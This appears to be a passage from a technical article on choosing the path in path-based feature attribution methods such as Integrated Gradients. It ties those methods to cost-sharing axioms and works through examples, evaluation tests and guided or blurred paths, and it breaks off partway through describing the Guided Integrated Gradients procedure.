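# Choosing the path in path-based feature attribution

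## What a path attribution is and why the path changes the scores

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing that output among the inputs. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and returns the probability that the photograph shows a goldfish. An attribution gives each pixel a positive or negative share of that probability, and the shares usually appear as a heat map over the picture. Path attribution methods start from a reference input, change it gradually into the real one, and credit each pixel with the change in output that its own change in brightness causes along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, Integrated Gradients, which changes all the pixels together along a straight line. Other paths between the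 same two inputs generally give different shares.

The model is a function f that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into one number. Each component xᵢ is a feature, such as a pixel, an image region, a word or a table column. The reference input x′, called the baseline, represents the absence of information. It is often a plain black image for image models and a vector of zeros for text models. The choice of baseline can change the scores a lot, so a fair comparison of paths has to keep it fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example with f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). The straight-line path from the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a score of ½. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, only x₂ changes along the path, so the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1.

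The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only feature i changes slightly. Computing the gradient once, at the input, is much simpler than following a path, but it can understate a feature's effect because a model's output often flattens out. Sarpong and Commey give the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which rises by about 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only about 0.034 at 1. The slope at the input is therefore small even though the feature caused the entire change. Adding up the slopes along the way from 0 to 1 credits the feature with that change.

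### The path integral

A path is a function γ(α) that begins at the baseline, γ(0) = x′, and ends at the input, γ(1) = x, as α runs from 0 to 1. The attribution of feature i is

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα

The first factor is the sensitivity of the output to feature i at the current point, and the second is the rate at which feature i is changing there. While a feature's value stays constant, nothing is added to its score, however steep the function is in that feature's direction. The scores depend on the route but not on how fast the path follows it, because doubling the speed over a stretch halves the time spent there and leaves the integral unchanged.

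Whatever the route, the attributions add up to the same total. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

d/dα f(γ(α)) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) = a₁ + … + aₙ, a property called completeness. The proof uses only the path's endpoints, not its shape, so completeness cannot help anyone choose a path. It holds even when the path depends on the model, as in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021).

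The proof requires the derivatives to exist along the path. Neural networks have kinks, where derivatives don't exist. Crossing a kink is harmless, but a path that runs along one can leave the attributions undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that Integrated Gradients is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the straight line between those points lies entirely on the kink.

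### One function, several answers

For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²·x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at the input (1, 2). Its partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂ for the first feature and x₁² for the second.

On the straight line, the point at time α is (α, 2α), so the features change at rates 1 and 2. The first feature's score is ∫ 2·α·2α dα = ∫ 4α² dα = 4/3, and the second feature's score is ∫ α²·2 dα = 2/3.

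A path can also change the features one at a time. If x₁ changes first, x₂ is still 0, so the output stays at 0 and x₁ gets a score of 0. Then x₂ rises from 0 to 2 with x₁ already at 1, and x₂ is credited with all of the output's increase of 2. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
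| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. This rule and the straight line both sound reasonable, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that for a product of powers like this one, with a zero baseline, the straight line divides the credit in proportion to the exponents (here 2 to 1) while the Shapley value divides it equally.

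Different paths give different scores when features interact, meaning that a group of features has an effect beyond the sum of its members' separate effects. Here, changing only x₁ has no effect, since f(1, 0) = 0, and the same is true of x₂, since f(0, 2) = 0. The entire change of 2 comes from changing both features, and the path determines how it is split between them.

With two features, we can use Green's theorem to calculate exactly how much the path matters. If two paths are monotone, meaning that no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value, the difference between the credits they give to x₁ is the integral of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between them. For the running example, that derivative is 2x₁. Its integral over the rectangle between the two one-at-a-time paths is 2, which is the gap between 0 and 2 in the table. Its integral over the triangle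 below the straight line is 4/3, which is the credit the straight line gives to x₁.

An additive function, f = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), has mixed derivatives of zero. Each partial derivative depends only on its own feature, so feature i receives gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ) on every path. Most models are only partly additive. If f were 3x₁ + x₁²x₂, every path would give x₁ 3 for the first term, and only the split of the remaining 2 between x₁ and x₂ would depend on the path.

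A path that doubles back can give a feature a negative score. If the path raises x₂ to 4 while x₁ is 0, moves x₁ to 1, and then lowers x₂ to 2, x₁ gets a credit of 4 and x₂ gets −2. The credits still add up to 2, as they must, but the negative score for x₂ comes entirely from the detour.

### Finite steps and what they cost

Nobody can integrate a deep network by hand, so a computer replaces the integral with a sum. For the straight line with m steps, Sundararajan and colleagues use

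aᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

In the running example, ten steps give 1.54 and 0.77, which add up to 2.31 rather than 2. A hundred steps give a total of about 2.03. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end brings the ten-step total to 1.995. Completeness is useful here because the gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change in output is a direct check on the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compares path methods on image classifiers using 200 steps from a black baseline, which it describes as standard practice.

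Each step requires one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the network from input to output. The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input and computes all n partial derivatives together, using a small multiple of the forward pass's computation. The straight line therefore requires m forward passes and m backward passes, however many features the input has.

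A path that switches features one at a time needs only forward passes, not gradients, because the integral over each feature's move equals the output after the move minus the output before it. But it needs one forward pass per feature, so a single order of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 model calls. The exact Shapley value averages over all n! orders of n features. Anyone who works with orders on images therefore has to group pixels into regions, sample a few orders, or both.

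The choice of path also affects running time. The points on a straight line are known in advance, so a graphics processor can process many of them at once. On a model-dependent path, each point depends on the gradient at the previous one. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that their method has the same asymptotic complexity as the straight line, but its steps cannot run in parallel for a single input. Myana and colleagues found that each of its steps takes substantially more computation.

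### The insertion and deletion tests

If several paths give complete attributions, choosing among them requires a test other than completeness. The usual two are the insertion and deletion tests from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Both rank the features from most to least important according to the attribution. The insertion test starts from an uninformative input, restores the features in that order, and records the model's output after each addition. A good ranking makes the output rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. The deletion test starts from the real input and removes the features in the same order. A good ranking makes the output drop early, which gives a small area.

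This three-feature example is rescaled from one in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022). The output is 0 at the baseline. Adding feature 1, 2 or 3 alone raises it to 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 respectively. Features 1 and 2 overlap, so together they raise it to only 0.7 instead of 1.0. Feature 3 always adds 0.2, so the full input gives 0.9. To compute the area under the curve, we join the points with straight lines and measure the horizontal axis as the fraction of features changed.

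| Ranking | Outputs under insertion | Insertion area | Outputs under deletion | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.583 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.417 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.617 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.483 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0.583 |

The third ranking does badly on both tests. Ranking 1, 3, 2 does best on insertion, because feature 2 adds little once feature 1 is present. Ranking 1, 2, 3 does best on deletion, because the output stays fairly high until both overlapping features are removed. This is also the ranking by Shapley value (0.45, 0.25 and 0.20), and Hama and colleagues use it to show that the Shapley order need not maximise the insertion area. The two tests favour different rankings because, again, the features interact. For an additive function, one ranking would be best on both.

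Some authors add up the outputs instead of joining them with lines. Hama and colleagues show that this shifts the area by an amount that does not depend on the order, so it does not affect comparisons between rankings. The choice of replacement values matters more. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can label an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. For deletion, they paint pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings.

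*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heat maps tend to do well on the deletion test and spread-out ones on the insertion test. It prefers deletion because the early, decisive steps stay close to a real image. Both tests use only the ranking of the scores, not their size, a limitation that Myana and colleagues stress. In the running example, the straight line's scores (4/3, 2/3) and the one-at-a-time path's scores (2, 0) would get identical marks because both rank x₁ first.

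### Which path?

Anyone using a path attribution therefore has to choose a path, and there are many options. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists paths that move the features with small gradients first, paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, paths through adversarial examples, randomly sampled paths, and paths that a generative model keeps close to realistic data. Since 2024, researchers have also searched directly over the orders in which features are inserted or deleted.

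The choice of path affects results on real networks. Myana and colleagues compared the straight line with the model-dependent path of Kapishnikov and colleagues on the image classifier MobileNetV4. The model-dependent path did better on insertion, where a higher area is better (0.356 against 0.169), but worse on deletion, where lower is better (0.563 against 0.467).

Even for a simple function, the choice between attributions can be partly a matter of taste. When the input to min(x₁, x₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to x₁, the feature that sets the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it treats symmetric features alike, but they concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. This leaves open which path to use, by what criterion to choose it, and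 how many passes through the model a better path justifies.

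## 1974 to 2023: What the axioms settle about the path

Long before deep learning, economists studied a version of this problem called cost sharing. Several users share a facility and must split the cost f(x) of serving them all, where xᵢ is the quantity user i demands. Each demand corresponds to a feature, the baseline is zero demand, and a user's share of the cost is an attribution. Cost sharing is more restricted than attribution for neural networks, because serving nobody costs nothing, extra demand never lowers the total cost, and no user has a negative share.

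Researchers in this field usually list properties, called axioms, that a fair rule ought to have, then prove which rules have all of them. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that firms could treat Lloyd Shapley's axioms for games as accounting conventions and use them to assign costs and set internal prices. The rule that later became Integrated Gradients comes from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Shapley, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. Inspired by that work, Billera and Heath showed in *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982) that exactly one procedure for dividing the cost of joint production has four properties they thought desirable.

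### Three ways to split a bill

Aumann-Shapley pricing raises all demands from zero in proportion to their final sizes, so its path is a straight line. Each user pays a price per unit equal to the marginal cost of their own service, averaged along that line.

The Shapley-Shubik rule charges each user their Shapley value, the average cost they add over all the orders in which users can join.

Serial cost sharing raises all demands at the same rate and stops each one when it reaches its final size. Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed it in *Serial Cost Sharing* for n users of a single good that gets more expensive to produce as output grows. The user with the smallest demand, q₁, pays 1/n of the cost of producing n·q₁, the total output if everyone demanded q₁. The user with the next smallest demand, q₂, pays the same amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the added cost of raising the other n − 1 demands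 from q₁ to q₂, and so on.

On the running example, f = x₁²·x₂ at the input (1, 2), the serial path follows the diagonal to (1, 1) and then raises x₂ alone. Along the diagonal, x₁ gets ∫ 2α·α dα = 2/3 and x₂ gets ∫ α² dα = 1/3. The last stretch adds f(1, 2) − f(1, 1) = 1 to x₂'s credit. The table also shows (x₁ + x₂)³, which depends only on total demand and gives a bill of 27.

| Rule | Path | Shares for x₁²·x₂ | Shares for (x₁ + x₂)³ |
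|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | Straight line | 4/3, 2/3 | 9, 18 |
| Shapley-Shubik | Average of both orders | 1, 1 | 10, 17 |
| Serial | Both together to (1, 1), then x₂ alone | 2/3, 4/3 | 4, 23 |

Each rule has an advantage. In the last column, Aumann-Shapley charges both users the average cost of 9 per unit. Serial cost sharing protects the small user from the big one. If the second user's demand rises from 2 to 9, the total bill rises to 1,000, but the first user still pays 4. Under Aumann-Shapley, the first user's share would rise from 9 to 100.

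Serial cost sharing has the drawback that it depends on the units of measurement. If we measure x₂ in units twice as large, the input in the running example becomes (1, 1), the serial path becomes the straight line, and the shares change from (2/3, 4/3) to (4/3, 2/3), although the costs are the same. Aumann-Shapley doesn't depend on the units, but it can reward a user for demanding more. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), the first user pays the whole cost of 1 at the input (1, 3). If that user raises their demand to 4, the cost rises to 3 and they pay nothing.

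Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, show that no rule of this kind escapes the trade-off. They consider four properties:

- Scale invariance: a change of units leaves the shares alone.
- Demand monotonicity: a user who demands more never pays less.
- Average-cost pricing when all the goods are the same.
- A cap on each user's share when all the goods are the same.

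Aumann-Shapley is the only method that satisfies both scale invariance and average-cost pricing, and serial cost sharing is the only one that satisfies both demand monotonicity and the cap. The methods that satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity are the weighted averages over one-at-a-time orders, which include Shapley-Shubik. Friedman and Moulin found no other compatible combination of the four axioms.

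### Friedman's theorem

All three rules use either a single path or an average of paths. Friedman (1997), in *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, proved that any rule satisfying two axioms must have this form. Additivity means that if the cost is a sum f + g, such as rent plus electricity, each user's share of the total is their share of f plus their share of g. The dummy axiom means that a user whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing. The resulting rules are mixtures of path methods, or weighted averages over possibly infinitely many monotone paths. The weights can depend on the demands but not on the cost function. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof, and most later arguments about neural networks cite that version.

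Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, explain part of the reason with a short argument using linearity, which extends additivity to weighted sums and differences. Suppose f and g have the same partial derivative with respect to x₁ everywhere. Then f − g doesn't depend on x₁, so x₁ gets zero credit for f − g and, by linearity, equal credit for f and g. A feature's credit can therefore depend only on the output's partial derivative with respect to that feature, as in the path integral.

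In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) consider demands that come in whole units and arrange them in a grid, where each edge raises one demand by one unit. An additive rule that satisfies the dummy axiom corresponds to one unit of flow through the grid from zero to x. Each edge carries some fraction of the flow, and the user whose demand rises along that edge pays that fraction of the added cost. Any such flow splits into paths. Moulin and Vohra credit this result to Wang and extend it to rules without the dummy axiom, where someone other than the user whose demand rises may have to pay. If every demand is 0 or 1, the paths are the n! orders in which users can join, as when someone switches on image regions one at a time.

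In the running example, the grid has three paths from (0, 0) to (1, 2). x₁ still gets 0 if it moves first and 2 if it moves last. The new path moves x₁ between the two steps of x₂ and gives it f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1. A rule that satisfies both axioms can give x₁ any weighted average of 0, 1 and 2. Two non-negative shares of a total of 2 must lie in that range anyway, so the axioms rule out nothing for this one function. They do restrict how the scores for different functions relate to each other, because the same weights apply to every function at that input.

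### The case for the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theory to neural networks in 2017 and added the axiom of implementation invariance, under which two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. They cited Friedman's theorem for the claim that only path methods satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two symmetric features equal credit whenever they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline.

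Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the idea with f = x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The credit to x₁ is the area of the unit square under the path, and the credit to x₂ is the area above it. The path (α, α²) credits 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, although the two features are interchangeable.

An S-shaped path could still divide the square equally, so the general proof uses a function chosen to fit the path. Suppose x₁ is greater than x₂ over a stretch of the path that starts with both equal to a and ends with both equal to b. Let g(z) be 0 for z below a, z − a between a and b, and b − a above b, and take f = g(x₁)·g(x₂). If the path is monotone, the output changes only during that stretch. There the path stays on one side of the diagonal, so the two areas differ and the symmetric features get unequal credit. Features that start equal and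 end equal must therefore stay equal along the whole path.

The argument says nothing about features that start or end with different values, and most features do. Lerma and Lucas used this gap to build a counterexample to uniqueness. For two features with a zero baseline and a positive input, their path is

γₖ(α) = α·xₖ − α(1 − α)·(x₁ − x₂)², for k = 1, 2

If x₁ = x₂, the last term vanishes and the path is straight, so the method preserves symmetry. Otherwise the path bends. In the running example, the path is (α², α + α²), which gives credits of 22/15 and 8/15 rather than the straight path's 4/3 and 2/3. At some other inputs, such as (1, 3), the path first takes x₁ below its baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a similar counterexample whose paths are always monotone.

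Lerma and Lucas admit that their path is artificial and see no reason to replace the straight line with it. Serial cost sharing is a more natural counterexample. It uses one monotone path and moves equal demands together, so it preserves symmetry, but its path bends whenever the demands differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger axiom, which requires that swapping the values of two symmetric features, in both the input and the baseline, also swaps their credits. They found that other paths still satisfy it, including the one serial cost sharing uses.

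Lerma and Lucas also corrected the conditions for completeness. The 2017 paper assumed a function that is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions, but it rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Completeness holds if the function has a bounded rate of change, as common networks do, and if its derivatives exist almost everywhere along the path itself. In economics, Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, proved that exactly one cost-sharing mechanism satisfies the standard axioms on a class of piecewise linear cost functions, which can have kinks. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z), are also piecewise linear before any final conversion to probabilities.

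### Why the theorem does not carry over directly

Lerma and Lucas's counterexample concerns the choice among paths. Lundstrom and colleagues found a problem with an earlier step, the claim that only path methods satisfy the axioms. Friedman's theorem covers smooth cost functions that never decrease and rules that never assign a negative share. A classifier's output can rise or fall as a pixel gets brighter, so its attributions must be able to be negative. Allowing negative attributions also means allowing paths along which a feature's value reverses direction.

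Their example is f = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0) and a path that goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). Moving across gives x₁ a credit of 1, and moving down gives x₂ a credit of −1. The credits sum to 0, which equals f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) as required, and this path method also satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. On any monotone path, x₂ stays at 0 because it has that value at both the baseline and the input, so both features get 0. Any mixture of monotone paths therefore also gives (0, 0), so this method, which gives (1, −1), is not such a mixture.

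The credits can be even more extreme if the path loops. A path that goes clockwise around the edge of the unit square k times and then straight to (1, 1) gives x₁ a credit of ½ + k and x₂ a credit of ½ − k. With k = 100, x₁ gets 100.5 and x₂ gets −99.5 for an output of 1, and the method still satisfies the four axioms.

Sundararajan and colleagues probably meant only monotone paths, since their text mentions paths that "monotonically interpolate" between the two points, although their formal definition omits this requirement. But they claimed that every method satisfying the axioms has this form, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that this is false. They found the same gap in two other uniqueness claims, both from 2020. In one of these, Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that any linear, scale-invariant attribution is the difference between two solutions to cost-sharing problems. For a model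 with one feature, reversing the sign of the correct attribution gives one that is linear and scale-invariant but is not such a difference.

Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, to repair the theorem. Under this axiom, no feature may get negative credit if the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. For smooth models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a mixture of monotone paths.

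The proof turns the network into a cost function. A smooth function on a bounded region has bounded slopes, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. For example, −x₁·x₂ falls everywhere inside the unit square, and adding x₁ + x₂ makes it non-decreasing there. Friedman's theorem applies to the new function, and linearity lets us subtract the linear function's credits, which are the same on every path. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max units if the attribution exists and almost none of the paths in the mixture spend time on a kink.

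Non-decreasing positivity seems hard to object to, and without it a method could give x₁ a credit of 100.5. But it excludes some paths that arise naturally. When an image brightens along a straight line, the activity of a neuron inside the network can rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this makes non-monotone paths useful for attributing an output to internal neurons. They conjecture, without proof, that the original axioms alone characterise mixtures of paths of limited length, including paths that turn back.

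### Four sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients

Mixtures of monotone paths include the straight line, Shapley-Shubik, serial cost sharing and many other methods. In 2023 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn collected four sets of axioms, each of which rules out every method except the straight line.

| Starting from | Axioms that leave only the straight line |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
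| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (networks with kinks also need non-decreasing positivity) |
| All attribution methods for analytic models | Credit in proportion to exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's scale or zero point, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the attributions if the model is adjusted to match. It closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Any input and baseline that differ in every feature can be rescaled to (1, …, 1) and (0, …, 0), so the path between those two points determines the path for every such pair. All features start equal and end equal on that path, so symmetry forces them to move together in a straight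 line. Rescaling a straight line gives another straight line, so the path is straight for all these pairs. Serial cost sharing fails this axiom, as the change of units showed.

How convincing this axiom is depends on the data. In a table with columns for age and income, the units are arbitrary, and it would be strange if switching income from dollars to cents changed which column mattered more. In an image, all pixels share one brightness scale and nobody rescales a single pixel, so someone who works only with images could reasonably reject the axiom.

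This characterisation also assumes a single path, which excludes Shapley-Shubik, a rule that preserves symmetry and is scale invariant but averages over n! paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction on the grounds that a single path requires the least computation of any mixture. People who use Shapley values sample some of the orders, so the saving is less than a factor of n!. Sundararajan and colleagues had another reason for preferring the straight line. They speculated that mixing some features at their input values with others at the baseline creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, which could distort the scores.

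Proportionality requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), the credits must be 9 and 18, which excludes the other two rules. This requirement makes sense for investors who put money into the same fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning, and few networks depend only on the sum of their inputs.

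Symmetric monotonicity compares credit per unit of movement, which is a feature's credit divided by its change from the baseline. If one model is everywhere at least as sensitive to feature j as another model is to feature i, then j must get at least as much credit per unit in the first model as i gets in the second. A feature that doesn't move gets no credit. The two models can be the same, so if a model is equally sensitive to two features everywhere, both must get the same credit per unit. For a function of the features' sum, this gives proportionality again, so a reason to doubt proportionality is also a reason to doubt symmetric monotonicity.

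The last set of axioms requires that credit for a product of powers, measured from the baseline, be split in proportion to the exponents, as the straight line does. It also requires that as a model's Taylor polynomials approach the model, their attributions approach the model's attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the Shapley value's equal split naive for a function such as x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, where the straight line gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit. This objection settles little, because resetting either feature to zero removes the entire output. Someone who wants to know what happens when a feature is missing therefore has a good reason to treat the two equally.

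Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove this last result for analytic models, which have no kinks. They connect it to ReLU networks by replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation, ln(1 + exp(βz))/β. As β grows, the Integrated Gradients scores of the smooth network approach those of the original if almost none of the straight line lies on kinks.

### Paths that depend on the model lose additivity

All of these results assume that the path can depend on the input and the baseline, but not on the model f. Many newer methods choose the path using the model's gradients or outputs, and they generally lose additivity.

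The proof is short. Write aᵢ(f; γ) for the credit that feature i gets from the function f on the path γ, and write γ_f for the path that the method chooses for f. On any one path the credits are additive, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The credit for f + g is therefore

aᵢ(f + g; γ_{f+g}) = aᵢ(f; γ_{f+g}) + aᵢ(g; γ_{f+g})

Additivity requires this to equal aᵢ(f; γ_f) + aᵢ(g; γ_g), which it does if all three paths are the same. If the paths differ and features interact, the credit for f on γ_{f+g} usually differs from the credit for f on γ_f, and the corresponding difference for g need not cancel this one.

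For example, suppose the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and the method first switches the feature that changes the output less on its own. For f = x₁·x₂ + 3x₁, changing x₁ alone adds 3 and changing x₂ alone adds nothing, so x₂ goes first, and the credits are 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For g = 5x₂, every path gives 0 to x₁ and 5 to x₂. Adding the credits for f and g gives (4, 5).

For f + g, however, changing x₂ alone adds 5, so the path changes x₁ first, and x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 6. Adding the term 5x₂ lowers the credit of x₁ from 4 to 3, even though the term doesn't contain x₁. The other axioms still hold. The credits add up to 9, a feature that the model doesn't use gets 0, and the path is monotone, so non-decreasing positivity holds.

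Additivity is useful for combining networks or outputs. With a fixed path, the attribution for an average of five networks is the average of their five attributions, and the attribution for the cat score minus the dog score is the difference between the two attributions. With a model-dependent path, each combination needs its own path and computation, and the result needn't agree with the separate attributions. Losing additivity matters less to someone who explains only one output of one network. A trained network rarely splits into parts that anyone wants to explain separately, unlike a bill, which often has separate parts such as rent and electricity.

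### What the axioms leave open

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and they note that in cost sharing no rule can have every desirable property. In their view, the less common axioms, such as proportionality, indicate when Integrated Gradients is the right choice, and other situations may call for axioms that exclude it.

None of these axioms guarantees that similar inputs get similar scores. For max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, the straight-line path gives all the credit to the larger feature, so the credits are 1 and 0 at the input (1, 0.99) but 0 and 1 at (0.99, 1). Shapley-Shubik gives 0.505 and 0.495 at the first input and the reverse at the second, so its scores barely change. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients can jump in this way when the model has kinks, but that its attributions change at a limited rate if the model's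 gradient does.

The axioms also don't restrict which inputs the path passes through, so the path need not stay near realistic data. A path chosen before anyone has seen the model can't be chosen to avoid regions where that model's gradients are erratic. Later work on shortest paths proposes another axiom, no-cancellation, which concerns positive and negative credits that offset each other.

Another option is to score the candidates numerically and take the best one. Friedman showed in the 1997 paper that when the goal is to minimise a concave function over all additive rules that satisfy the dummy axiom, the optimum is a single path, which one can search for using optimal control. Making the credits as unequal as possible is a goal of this kind, because averaging several paths never gives a larger variance across features than the best of those paths alone. In the running example, averaging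 the two one-at-a-time orders turns scores of 2 and 0 into 1 and 1. But the best path usually differs between functions, so choosing it separately for each model gives up additivity.

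## 2020 to 2026: Choosing the next step by the size of the gradient

Heat maps from the straight-line path often have bright specks in parts of a photograph unrelated to the predicted class. Kapishnikov and colleagues traced some of this noise to the path. In one of their photographs, the output hardly changes over the last 70% of the straight line, but the gradient stays large. They found that the gradient's length exceeded the output's rate of change along the path by an order of magnitude.

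With thousands of pixels, the output can be flat along the path even where the gradient is large, unlike in the earlier single-feature example of 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, where a flat output means a small gradient. The output's rate of change is a sum with one term per pixel. Large positive and negative terms can cancel in that sum, but each pixel's own term still counts toward its credit. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the straight line resemble each other, so a pixel's unwanted credit builds up along the path, whereas it would mostly cancel if the pixel's terms switched sign at random.

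For example, let f = x₁ + 10x₁(x₂ − x₃), with the baseline at (0, 0, 0) and the input at (1, 1, 1). On the straight line, x₂ and x₃ stay equal, so the output follows x₁ from 0 to 1. But the partial derivatives with respect to x₂ and x₃ are 10x₁ and −10x₁. The scores are therefore 1, 5 and −5, and the two features whose effects cancel all along the path get the largest scores in magnitude.

The saturated region is the flat stretch where the output has nearly reached its final value. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) uses the image classifier Inception-v3 to compute separate attributions for the unsaturated first part of the straight line and the saturated rest. The saturated part gave noisier heat maps, and its scores had little in common with those from the unsaturated part. The full attribution was closer to the saturated part's attribution, so the less informative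 gradients dominated the total. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at a single point, 2% of the way along the line, explains the classification well.

### A fixed path from blurred to sharp

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduced Blur Integrated Gradients, which uses a different fixed path that starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it. Let L(α) be the image after a Gaussian blur of strength α, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The path follows L(α) from a large α down to 0, and each pixel's credit is the usual path integral.

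The blurred image obeys the diffusion equation ∂L/∂α = ¼∇²L. The right-hand side measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours, so it is large at edges. A pixel therefore changes most, and can receive the most attribution, at the level of blur where an edge through it appears.

This shows the scale at which the model recognises something. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, most of the credit for "steel arch bridge" came as the blur width fell from 6 to 3. For "maltese dog", most of it came as the width fell from 3 to 0, probably because telling dog breeds apart depends on fine detail.

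Xu and colleagues justify the path with the condition that blurring must never make a bright peak brighter or a dark dip darker, since that would create features the photograph doesn't contain. Among blurs that treat all directions and scales alike, only the Gaussian meets this condition. Fading to black mildly violates it by deepening dark dips, and a baseline of random noise can create new peaks and dips. In one example, the noise baseline led to credit for starfish features where there was no starfish.

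They also say that the method removes the need for a baseline. This slightly overstates the case, because someone still has to decide how much blur leaves no information. The path isn't monotone. A dark pixel beside a bright spot first brightens as the glow around the spot contracts, then darkens again, so the theorems about monotone paths don't apply to this path. But the path doesn't depend on the model, which keeps the method additive and lets a computer process all the steps at once.

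### Guided Integrated Gradients: smallest gradients first

Kapishnikov and colleagues let the model choose the route. They wanted a path that minimises

ℓ = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |(∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α)| dα

This is the total credit handed out along the path, with negative credit counted as positive. By completeness it can't be less than the size of the change in output. In the three-feature example the straight line gives 1 + 5 + 5 = 11, against a minimum of 1. Finding the best path would require knowing the gradient everywhere, so Guided Integrated Gradients uses a greedy search. From the baseline, it repeats these steps T times:

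1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final brightness, select the 10% with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
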